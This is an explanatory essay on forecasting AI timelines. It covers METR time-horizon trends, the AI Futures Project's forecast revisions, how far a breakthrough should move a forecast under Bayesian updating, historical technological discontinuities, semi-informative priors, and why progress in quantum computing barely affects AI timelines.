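A computational physicist who blogs as titotal had criticised this assumption in the group's earlier model, published in 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The forecasters gave superexponential growth a probability of about 40%. According to titotal, they barely justified the shape of their curve, although many curves grow faster than an exponential. Two such curves could fit the historical data closely, yet by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of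 only a few months. The model also started every simulation from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's figures have wide error bars.

Lifland checked titotal's draft for errors, accepted some criticisms and agreed to change the description of the model, but he disagreed about the method in general. He later wrote that he was glad he had not relied on the old model alone. Its median for a milestone slightly stronger than the automated coder was December 2028, while his own forecast, which allowed for unknown mistakes, was 2030.

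Later results do not clearly favour either side. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027*, which had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of that year. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours a few months later than the curve predicted, a much shorter delay than the commenter expected, although on a revised set of tasks. A constant doubling time of two or three months would fit those two results just as well, so they do not show that doublings are getting easier.

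### Three revisions in nine months

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts three times between December 2025 and August 2026. The dates below are medians for the automated coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

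The December model gave later dates than the one published with *AI 2027*, mainly because the AI Futures Project now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. In April the dates became earlier by at least 18 months. The project attributed this to switching to Time Horizon 1.1 and adding new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

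These changes are enough to explain a large shift. Going from a one-hour horizon to one year of work takes about 11 doublings. Shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 moves the forecast about 16 months earlier, and reducing the required horizon from three years to one moves it another six months earlier. The combined change is smaller in the full model because that model also has later doublings speeding up.

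The August revision came mostly from the new methods and moved both forecasters' medians forward by roughly half a year. Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that they were moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland set his dates later than his model's to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%.

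Their August medians span just over two years, but the dates by which they are 90% confident differ far more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. All these forecasts predate November's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, in which METR estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Kokotajlo then came to expect very rapid AI-driven progress in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

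### From tests to real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than ordinary work. Second Thoughts describes METR's 16-point scale for how messy a task is. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found fairly similar trends for its tidier and messier tasks, but none of these was as messy as a research project. Results may also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, but often with less reliable data than for software.

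Data from AI companies now allow a more direct comparison. Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI estimate accounts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons projected from ECI scores are 33 times as long as his OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as his Google estimate.

Part of this gap comes from how each source times people. METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert who knows the particular problem might be up to ten times faster. That could account for most of the gap on a logarithmic scale, but a factor of three or four would remain. The projected horizons are also longer than any METR has directly measured.

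Naam also argues that real-work horizons are growing much more slowly than projected. This appears to be true at 80% success, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows rapid improvement on longer tasks. The estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones.

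Both findings can be correct if many failures have little to do with task length. An agent may fail a ten-minute task because it lacks background knowledge or a tool breaks, and such failures keep the 80% horizon short even while the agent gets much better at long tasks. Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

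If real-work horizons are 33 times shorter than the projections but grow equally fast, they are five doublings behind, a delay of about 20 months at four months per doubling. If they grow more slowly, the delay keeps increasing. A forecaster who relies on METR's trend should therefore add at least a year or two before expecting the same reliability on real research, unless the requirement already allows for the difference. Kokotajlo and Lifland set requirements of a year or more, much longer than most individual programming tasks, partly to allow for this difference.

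## How far a surprising breakthrough should move a forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, partly because a new model had impressed him. We can check whether a change like this is the right size in two ways. If the forecast uses effective compute, we can convert the size of the breakthrough directly into months. The rules of probability limit how far news can justify moving a forecast that relies on broader judgement.

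### Converting a breakthrough into time

As before, the wait for AGI is log(*R*/*C*) / log *g* years, where *R* is the effective compute it needs, *C* is what the largest training run provides today, and *g* is the yearly growth factor. A breakthrough that makes every operation *m* times as useful raises *C* to *mC* at once, which shortens the wait to log(*R*/*mC*) / log *g*. Subtracting the second wait from the first gives:

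time saved = log *m* / log *g* years

*R* and *C* cancel out, so forecasters can agree on how much time a breakthrough saves even if they disagree about how much compute AGI needs. The exception is a breakthrough so large that it meets the whole requirement at once.

| Gain from the breakthrough | Growth of 15x a year | Growth of 6x a year | Growth of 4.5x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 3 months | 5 months | 6 months |
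| 10x | 10 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 100x | 20 months | 31 months | 37 months |
| 1,000x | 31 months | 46 months | 55 months |

A breakthrough saves less time when effective compute is growing fast, because developers would soon have made the same gain anyway. If growth is going to slow before AGI, the time saved depends on the growth rate just before AGI arrives, since the breakthrough removes the last part of the wait. Someone who expects growth to fall from 15x to 4.5x a year in 2029, and AGI to arrive in 2033, should therefore move their AGI forecast 18 months earlier after a surprise 10x gain.

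The gain also has to apply to the abilities AGI needs. A method that cuts the compute needed for programming tenfold but does nothing for judgement may save much less than the table suggests.

### Gains that the trend already includes

A forecaster who assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year has already assumed that researchers will keep making breakthroughs, because the historical trend includes the transformer and every other past advance. A new breakthrough should therefore change the forecast date only if it produces gains beyond the usual rate.

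Suppose researchers find a method that makes training 2.5 times as efficient, and other improvements that year double efficiency on top of that. Efficiency has grown 5x instead of the expected 3x, so the unexpected part is a factor of 1.67. At 15x annual growth in effective compute, that moves the forecast a little over two months earlier. If the new method were the year's only improvement, efficiency would have grown 2.5x, less than the expected 3x, and the forecast should move slightly later despite the breakthrough.

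### Reasoning models and Mythos

The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 were a larger surprise. By the estimate given earlier, reasoning training was worth about as much as a 10x increase in pre-training compute. At 15x growth per year, that saves at most ten months, or about five if it replaced a normal year's algorithmic progress.

A breakthrough matters far more if it also speeds up later progress. Wiblin (2026) says that ECI scores have risen two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Epoch estimated a smaller speedup of about 90%, beginning some months before the first reasoning model. Reasoning training may therefore explain only part of the acceleration.

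Even on Epoch's estimate, the effect on dates is large. If AGI required another 60 ECI points, getting there would take about seven and a half years at the old rate of roughly 8 points a year, but four years at 15 points a year.

It can take a year or more to tell a one-time gain from a faster rate of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, initially expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025. He thought 2025 had been unusually fast because developers were making easy gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that some of the progress came from higher spending per task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reversed that forecast after several models exceeded his expectations.

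The same question came up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), Mythos scored about 8 points more on Anthropic's own version of the ECI than a model released two months earlier, a figure read from a graph. At the previous rate of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months, so Mythos was about four months ahead of the trend. The "eight months" in the title comes instead from a slope that Anthropic fitted to the scores.

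If Mythos marked the start of faster progress, the forecast would have to change much more. Forecasting AI Futures entered a time horizon that doubles every month into the AI Futures Project's model and got a date of about February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, scored in line with the old trend. This is limited evidence against faster progress, because Mythos may belong to a larger class of model. Still, moving the date by four months and waiting for more results would have been a better response than extrapolating from a single model.

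### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often other technologies progress abruptly. The researchers collected 38 trends from about 21 areas, including bridge lengths, explosives and chess programs. They measured each jump by how many years early it came. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

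The study counted every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, in 20 of the 38 trends. Many came from trends too irregular to show what progress would otherwise have been. Only ten events produced a large discontinuity that was also a clear break from the earlier trend.

| Event | Measure | Size of discontinuity |
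| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in image recognition | under 10 years |

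Large, clear discontinuities occurred at about 0.1% per trend per year, but accounted for an average of 14% of each trend's total progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities. The two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had no discontinuity equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate, although the image recognition data covered only two years before AlexNet.

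These rates are hard to apply to AI today because AI improves much faster. If a technology improves 5% a year, a sudden 1.6x gain puts it ten years ahead. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the same gain puts it only about five months ahead, and a ten-year discontinuity would require a gain of about 59,000x. A breakthrough in AI can therefore be large by the standards of other fields and still move the date by less than a year.

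Forecasters have some reason to watch for faster progress after a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The observation also concerns jumps of ten years or more, so it's weak evidence about what follows an AI model that is four months ahead of trend.

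A jump can also come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes gradually got faster after 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were far faster than ships. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, and Grace points out that someone who followed the rising speed of rockets could have predicted it.

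Wiblin gives a similar explanation for the excitement about coding agents in December 2025. Agents had become less likely to fail at each step of a long task, until handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. The change seemed sudden to users, but a forecaster who tracked the error rate would have needed to revise their forecast much less.

### Bayes' rule

Many forecasts do not use a formula for effective compute, and much of the news about AI doesn't come with an efficiency gain to put into one. Bayes' rule covers these cases. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

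new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose Ruth gives a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that AGI will arrive early, meaning by the end of 2030. A developer then releases a very strong model. Ruth would have given such a model a 60% chance of appearing by now if AGI is going to arrive early, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds double to 6 to 7, and her new probability is 6/13, or 46%.

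An observation can be very surprising without being strong evidence. If Ruth had given the model a 6% chance in the first case and a 3% chance in the second, it would have surprised her much more, but the ratio would still be 2. An impressive model that is equally likely under both hypotheses should not change her forecast at all.

Wiblin describes how opinion about AI swung in late 2025 while the underlying trend changed much less. GPT-5, released in August, was right on trend, yet much of the public considered it a flop. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and said that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, he wrote that AI was dramatically refactoring his profession. A forecaster who had expected the trend to continue had little reason to change their timeline after GPT-5, but one who had expected GPT-5 to beat the trend had a reason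 to lengthen theirs.

We can also use Bayes' rule to work out from a revision how strong the forecaster must have considered the evidence. In August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Ajeya Cotra revised the forecast from her biological anchors report. The table compares her revision with Greenblatt's in early 2026.

| Forecast | Before | After | Implied likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
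| Cotra: transformative AI by 2030 | 8% | 15% | 2.0 |
| Cotra: transformative AI by 2050 | 47% | 60% | 1.7 |
| Greenblatt: full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 15% | 26–30% | 2.0–2.4 |

Cotra took her earlier figures directly from her model, which she thought gave too much probability to early dates. Her personal forecast for 2030 was therefore probably below 8%, which would make the first ratio larger than 2. Her median moved from about 2050 to 2040.

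A summary of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives three main reasons for the change. She set a lower bar for what would count as transformative, thought training with quick feedback might be enough to reach it, and had seen faster progress than she expected. Lowering the bar changed what she was forecasting, or what she thought it would take, so the implied ratios overstate how much she learned from two years of AI progress.

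The *Two year update* revised the probability of transformative AI to 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040. A reader noticed that, if it had not arrived by 2036, these numbers would imply a 23% chance of it arriving in the next four years (15 of the remaining 65 percentage points), which the reader thought was high. Conditional probabilities like this one are useful to check after any revision, because changing a few headline dates can produce odd probabilities between them.

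### Where the starting probability comes from

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson proposes a way to choose one without judging how close AI is to human ability. He treats each year of AI research since 1956 as an attempt to build AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

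Davidson starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* attempts without success, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. Counting each year as an attempt, there had been 64 years without AGI by the end of 2020, so the chance was 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Davidson considers this far too optimistic for such an ambitious project.

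He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, his preferred version of the rule is:

chance of success next year = 1 / (*N* + years without success)

| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2021 | Chance by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1% |

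The yearly chance of AGI falls as years pass without it, but it falls slowly if the forecaster expected a long project from the start. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance by less than a fifth. The lack of AGI so far is therefore only weak evidence that it won't arrive soon.

Davidson favoured first-year chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on how long other ambitious research projects had taken and how rarely technology has transformed work. He also tried defining attempts by growth in the number of researchers or in compute, instead of by years. Compute was growing fast, so defining attempts that way put many more of them before 2036 and gave a central estimate of 15%. When he combined the versions and allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he got 8% by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

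A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's report, objected that AI research had no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson accepts that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic. He compared his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly chances agreed within a factor of two, though he says this comparison isn't conclusive.

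More seriously, the model leaves out all evidence about how capable AI is. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI, but it now probably makes them too low. Raising his 8% chance of AGI by 2036 to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of about 12. That is a reasonable total update for more than five years of rapid progress, but it would be an extraordinary one for a single model release.

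### Counting one advance once

When a new model comes out, its developer usually publishes test results, other organisations run their own tests, staff describe how useful it is, and journalists report all of this. Suppose Ruth reads five reports about the same strong model and applies a likelihood ratio of 2 to each. Her odds rise by a factor of 32, and her probability goes from 30% to 93%. If the last four reports only repeat the first, she should apply the ratio only once, which raises her probability to 46%.

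The correct ratio for each later report depends on how much more probable that report is under one hypothesis than the other, given what the forecaster already knows. For a news article about published test results, the ratio is close to 1. An independent test that confirms the first result should shift the forecast more, because it reduces the chance that the result was a mistake.

Several strong models in a row are also more informative than several reports about one. Greenblatt wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and a rival OpenAI model had exceeded his expectations, but this alone didn't change his forecast much, since some models will always be large jumps. Then Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. He had also seen AI systems complete programming projects that would take people months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. He had expected time horizons on such projects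 to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now looked more like 20 times as long.

Forecasters can also double-count an effect that their own forecast already includes. AI that is more useful to researchers speeds up AI progress, but Redwood Research warns that Greenblatt's forecast already included faster progress as AI got closer to automating research. A strong model shows that this point is nearer, which is a reason to revise the forecast, but a second revision for the research the model will accelerate would count that acceleration twice.

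### Expected updates cancel out

Before the strong model appeared, Ruth could have worked out how she would respond to either outcome. She gave the model a 60% chance of appearing if AGI was going to arrive early and a 30% chance if not, so its overall chance was 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%. Her probability of early AGI would rise from 30% to 46% if the model appeared and fall to 20% if it didn't. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.39 × 46% + 0.61 × 20% = 30%, the same as her starting probability.

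A consistent forecaster's current probability always equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If Ruth planned to move to 46% after a strong model and stay at 30% after a weak one, and that average came to 36%, her forecast should already be 36%. Anyone who would shorten a timeline after an impressive model must therefore be willing to lengthen it after a disappointing one.

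The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model gave later dates than the one before it, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved them earlier. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved them slightly earlier again.

Upward and downward moves need not be equally common. In Davidson's model, every year without AGI slightly lowers the next year's chance, and the small chance that AGI arrives balances these frequent small declines. The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2030, not to the median date. A forecaster whose distribution has a long tail of late dates may expect the median to move earlier most of the time and occasionally to move much later.

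A long run of revisions in one direction should worry a forecaster. If each revision were equally likely to be earlier or later, five in a row in the same direction would happen one time in 16. The evidence may have been that one-sided, or the forecaster may be revising too little each time, perhaps out of attachment to an old estimate.

Cotra's record suggests that underreaction is a real risk. She shortened her timeline in 2022, then made a set of predictions on 14 January 2026 about the year ahead. By early March, she already considered the ones about software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). A forecaster in this position should ask whether the next revision will probably be to an earlier date and, if so, make part of it now.

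Forecasters can also concede a miss too quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra says she had predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. News of AI systems proving dozens of obscure theorems convinced her that this prediction, too, had failed. When she checked, the result was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### When the evidence is itself uncertain

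Bayes' rule as used so far assumes that the observation definitely happened. News about AI is often less reliable, since a developer may exaggerate or a test may contain errors. A rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey handles this by averaging over both possibilities:

new probability = *q* × (probability if the report is true) + (1 − *q*) × (probability if it is false)

Here *q* is the chance that the report is true, given its source and everything else known. If Ruth is only 70% confident that the new model is as strong as its developer claims, her probability of early AGI becomes 0.7 × 46% + 0.3 × 20% = 38%. If she still puts the chance of such a model at 39%, as she did before hearing the claim, her forecast stays at 30%.

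In an important survey, Anthropic's technical staff put their productivity gain from Mythos at about 4x on average. Greenblatt responded in April 2026 with Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which set out how his forecast would change if the figure were real. His median wait for the automated coder would fall from four years to about 1.3. His median wait for a later milestone, when a company would be better off losing its human AI researchers than going back to 2020-era AI, would fall from five years to about 2.5.

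He used "real" to mean that Anthropic would find its AI tools as useful as having every technical employee work without AI but four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. This is a stricter standard than needing four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI, because without AI people would have chosen different tasks.

Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that standard and guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.55x. The survey was an informal Slack poll with 130 responses from staff who chose to take part. They picked from fixed options, and the question included an example of 1.25x that may have influenced their answers, according to Forecasting AI Futures. Anthropic warned that quick reactions to such a question are unlikely to be reliable.

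A 4x gain would change Greenblatt's dates almost entirely because it would mean that AI was already further along than he had realised. In the earlier formula, he would raise his estimate of today's level of ability, and also his estimate of its growth rate, but by much less.

Jeffrey's rule shows why the survey could matter so much in principle and yet hardly move Greenblatt's forecast. If the 4x figure were real, his median for an automated coder would be about 1.3 years away, so he would give a 50% chance of one within that time. Suppose he would otherwise give 15%, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the figure is real. His overall probability is then 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 15%, or about 17%. If better evidence raised the chance that the figure was real to 50%, it would rise to about 33%.

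Stating such a conclusion in advance makes it harder to explain the evidence away later and helps other people see what is worth measuring. Greenblatt expected some people at Anthropic to lengthen their timelines if the true gain turned out to be much lower than they believed. He asked Anthropic to publish the details of its survey and suggested that an outside group question employees and managers at AI companies, preferably in the same way at each company.

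## What progress in quantum computing says about AI timelines

News about other technologies can lead people to revise their AI timelines, and there has been a lot of news about quantum computing since late 2024. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of the two, and *n* qubits together can be in a combination of all 2^*n* possible strings of 0s and 1s. Measuring them gives only one string, so a quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement. Heat and vibration easily disturb qubits, so engineers use error correction, which spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. This helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, because otherwise correction adds more errors than it removes. A fault-tolerant quantum computer corrects its own errors well enough to run long programs.

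Google's 105-qubit Willow chip crossed that threshold in late 2024, according to Discover's *Quantum Computing Is Beginning to Take Shape*. In October 2026, Quantinuum reported about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking on its 98-qubit Helios machine, compared with 772 for Willow, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Those tests measured how well the machines store information. Useful programs are still a long way off. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical use in chemistry, materials science and code-breaking will take 10^9 to 10^12 operations.

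Progress in quantum computing could bear on AI timelines in four ways. Quantum computers might train AI models faster. They might also simulate materials well enough to help engineers design better ordinary chips. The record of experts who predicted when quantum computers would arrive might show how far to trust experts who make similar predictions about AI. Finally, quantum researchers now use AI, so their results might show how much AI speeds up research. Faster training and better materials should barely change a forecast for the next ten years. The experts' record and the use of AI in quantum research justify small revisions at most.

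### Quadratic speedups and the break-even time

For most problems of wide practical interest, the best quantum speedup researchers can prove is quadratic. The standard example is Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm. To find one marked item among a trillion, a classical computer must check about half a trillion items on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about a million steps.

Each of those steps takes much longer, though. Current quantum technology is unlikely ever to perform basic operations faster than classical computers do, according to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on a workshop of the US National Quantum Initiative. Any advantage must therefore come from needing fewer operations.

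Suppose a problem takes *M* steps on a quantum computer and *M*² steps on a classical one. If the quantum computer performs *q* steps a second and the classical one performs *c*, their run times are *M*/*q* and *M*²/*c*. These are equal when *M* = *c*/*q*. Putting that value into *M*/*q* gives:

break-even run time = *c* / *q*²

The classical computer is faster on any problem that the quantum computer solves in less than this break-even time. The formula divides by the square of the quantum rate, so a slow quantum computer is at a severe disadvantage. If the speedup is larger, so that the classical computer needs *M*^*d* steps, the break-even time becomes (*c*/*q*)^(1/(*d*−1)) / *q*. The table uses an illustrative quantum rate of 10,000 steps a second.

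| Speedup | Against 10^13 classical steps a second | Against 10^17 classical steps a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic (*d* = 2) | 28 hours | 32 years |
| Cubic (*d* = 3) | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Quartic (*d* = 4) | 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds |

These figures assume that each step is one basic operation. If a step takes a thousand operations on both machines, both rates fall a thousandfold and the first figure rises from 28 hours to about three years.

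*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula and applies it to a superconducting quantum computer. It estimates that one error-corrected logic gate would take about 170 microseconds, while an ordinary chip does a comparable operation in under a nanosecond. A step of only 100 gates would then take 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on one classical processor core, so the break-even time would be 2.4 hours. Against 3,000 cores working in parallel, the break-even time would rise to about 300 days, and correcting the quantum computer's errors would probably take thousands of cores anyway. In a more realistic example, the optimisation method simulated annealing, the break-even time was 320 days against a single core.

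*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) uses assumptions that favour the quantum computer even more. It compares a hypothetical future machine, with 10,000 logical qubits that can all be operated on at once, with a single classical chip the size of Nvidia's A100. The quantum computer would perform about 10,500 16-bit multiplications a second. The A100 performs 195 trillion, and a chip built specially for the task could perform 550 trillion. With one multiplication per step, the formula gives a break-even time of about 20 days against the A100 and 58 days against the special chip. The paper's limit for a useful answer is a million seconds, or about 12 days. To match the special chip within that limit, a quantum algorithm with a quadratic speedup could use only a fifth of a multiplication per step. The paper therefore lists many current quantum approaches to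 machine-learning training among the likely dead ends.

AI developers also train on many chips at once. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, could perform about 6 × 10^20 operations a second at 40% utilisation. A quantum computer with a quadratic speedup that ran 10,000 steps a second would take about 190,000 years to catch up with Colossus 2. To catch up within a 100-day training run, it would have to run about 800 times faster. Splitting a Grover search among 100 quantum computers makes it only 10 times faster.

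To train a neural network, software calculates which direction to move every parameter at each update, so it never has to search blindly through all the possible settings. A large model may need around a million updates, and even the square root of the number of possible settings is astronomically larger than that.

### Loading data and training quantum models

Some quantum algorithms could offer much more than a quadratic speedup. The best-known one solves systems of linear equations, and under the right conditions its run time grows with the logarithm of the number of equations. It could be relevant to AI because training consists mostly of linear algebra, but the speedup disappears if the computer first has to load the equations from ordinary memory, or if the user wants to read out the full solution. Loading a billion numbers takes at least a billion operations, however quickly the quantum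 computer then solves the equations.

Hoefler and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical future quantum computer could read one gigabit a second, about a ten-thousandth of the rate of an existing chip. If a developer used it to help train a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, loading the parameters once would take about four and a half hours. They would need to be reloaded after each update, and loading them a million times would take about 500 years. Quantum computers are therefore better suited to problems that involve little data and a lot of calculation, such as finding the energy of a molecule, than to AI training, which involves an enormous amount of both.

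Exponential speedups can also disappear when someone finds a better classical algorithm. A quantum algorithm published in 2016 for recommending products to customers seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that comes close to matching it. The quantum algorithm assumed that the data were already stored in a convenient form, and Tang showed that a classical computer could exploit the same form by sampling from it. Researchers then used the idea to challenge several other claimed speedups in machine learning. The classical algorithms closed the exponential gap, but they can still be slow in practice, and they work only when a few underlying patterns explain most of the data. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) lists predictability as a property of an ideal quantum advantage, meaning good evidence that the machine will do something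 fundamentally beyond classical computers, and its first example is recommendation systems.

Smaller speedups have shrunk in the same way. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who supervised Tang's work, mentions a recent case in the comments on his November 2025 blog post *Quantum computing: too much to handle!* Researchers had found quartic speedups for some special optimisation problems, but at least some of these went back to quadratic when classical algorithms improved.

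Another approach is to build the AI model itself out of quantum gates and train it by adjusting their settings. Google researchers found in 2018 that many large circuits have "barren plateaus", where changing a setting hardly affects the result, so there is too little signal to show which way to adjust it. The typical slope, meaning how much the result changes as a setting changes, shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, *n*. If it shrinks as 2^(−*n*/2), a 50-qubit circuit has slopes of about 3 × 10^−8, and distinguishing one of them from zero takes about 10^15 runs, or more than 3,000 years at 10,000 runs a second. Designers can avoid the plateaus by using more restricted circuits, but a classical computer can often simulate those.

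Two recent results are the strongest evidence against this pessimism. In 2025 Google researchers reported a quantum generative model that avoided barren plateaus. They trained it on a 68-qubit processor to produce data patterns that they argued no classical computer could produce. But the patterns came from quantum circuits, so the result is little evidence of how well such a model would handle text or images.

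*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) goes further because it concerns ordinary data. It offers a proof that a small quantum computer can classify and compress huge datasets, while any classical machine that predicts equally well must be exponentially larger, even if it has unlimited time. The quantum computer avoids the loading problem by processing random samples one at a time and never storing the dataset.

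The advantage is in memory, though, and memory isn't the main limit on training. For data with a trillion features, the quantum computer might need only thousands of logical qubits, but a trillion 16-bit numbers take up two terabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. Each sample still has to pass through the slow quantum computer. Sorting data into classes is also much simpler than training a model that can write software.

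A November 2026 review, with contributors from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and several universities, covers 24 tasks with credible arguments for a quantum advantage. The tasks include linear algebra and data analysis, but the review warns that the overhead of loading data, correcting errors and reading out results could cancel the gains, according to the Czech news report *Kvantový procesor s tisíci qubity, oprava AI modelů bez přetrénování, hybridní qubity* on Lupa.cz. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, Aaronson wrote in December 2025 that he expected quantum computers to bring some modest benefits for machine learning eventually, but probably not for a while.

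A 1% chance that quantum computers will make frontier training ten times cheaper by 2035 seems generous. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a tenfold gain is worth about ten months, so a 1% chance of that gain should bring the expected date forward by about three days. Quantum computing matters more for forecasts with a long tail after 2040, because the hardware and algorithms could improve a great deal by then.

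### Simulating materials for better chips

The case for quantum computers is much stronger in chemistry and materials science. The equations governing electrons are well known, but a classical computer can solve them exactly for only a few electrons, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) recounts how Richard Feynman proposed using a quantum machine for such problems. Hoefler and colleagues call these fields the most promising application because the input is small and the speedup can be exponential.

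Better simulations on quantum computers might help engineers find materials for faster or more efficient chips, but this would take a long time to affect AI. A program of 10^9 operations would take 28 hours at 10,000 operations a second, and one of 10^12 would take more than three years. Once engineers had found a promising material, a chipmaker would have to produce it reliably and redesign its manufacturing process to use it. Intel announced a new insulating material for its transistors in 2003, after years of research, and shipped the first chips that used it in 2007. Once the new chips shipped, AI companies would need time to buy them, install them and train a model. If a useful quantum computer started work in 2030, the first AI models trained on the resulting chips would probably appear in the late 2030s.

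The gain would also have to exceed normal progress. AI chip performance per dollar already improves about 1.49x a year, partly because of new materials. A material that doubled performance would equal less than two years of that trend, and one that only helped chipmakers stay on the trend should not change the forecast.

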